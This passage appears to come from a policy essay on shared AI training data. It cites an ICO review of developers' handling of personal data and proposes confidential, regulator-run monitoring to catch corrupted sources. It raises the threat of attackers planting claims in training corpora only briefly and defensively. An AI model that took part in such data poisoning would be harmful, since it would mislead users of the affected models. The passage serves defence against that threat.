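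Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined several leading developers over two years and found that many didn't sufficiently understand whether their datasets contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Developers who have trouble finding personal information in their datasets may find it just as hard to identify planted claims, though the review wasn't about corrupted data.

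None of this includes regular monitoring of shared data for corruption. A body doing this would need to know which snapshots, derived corpora and filters each developer used. It could then warn every affected company when someone found a bad source. Developers might give this information to a regulator in confidence, which would protect trade secrets and keep attackers from getting a list of the best sites to target.
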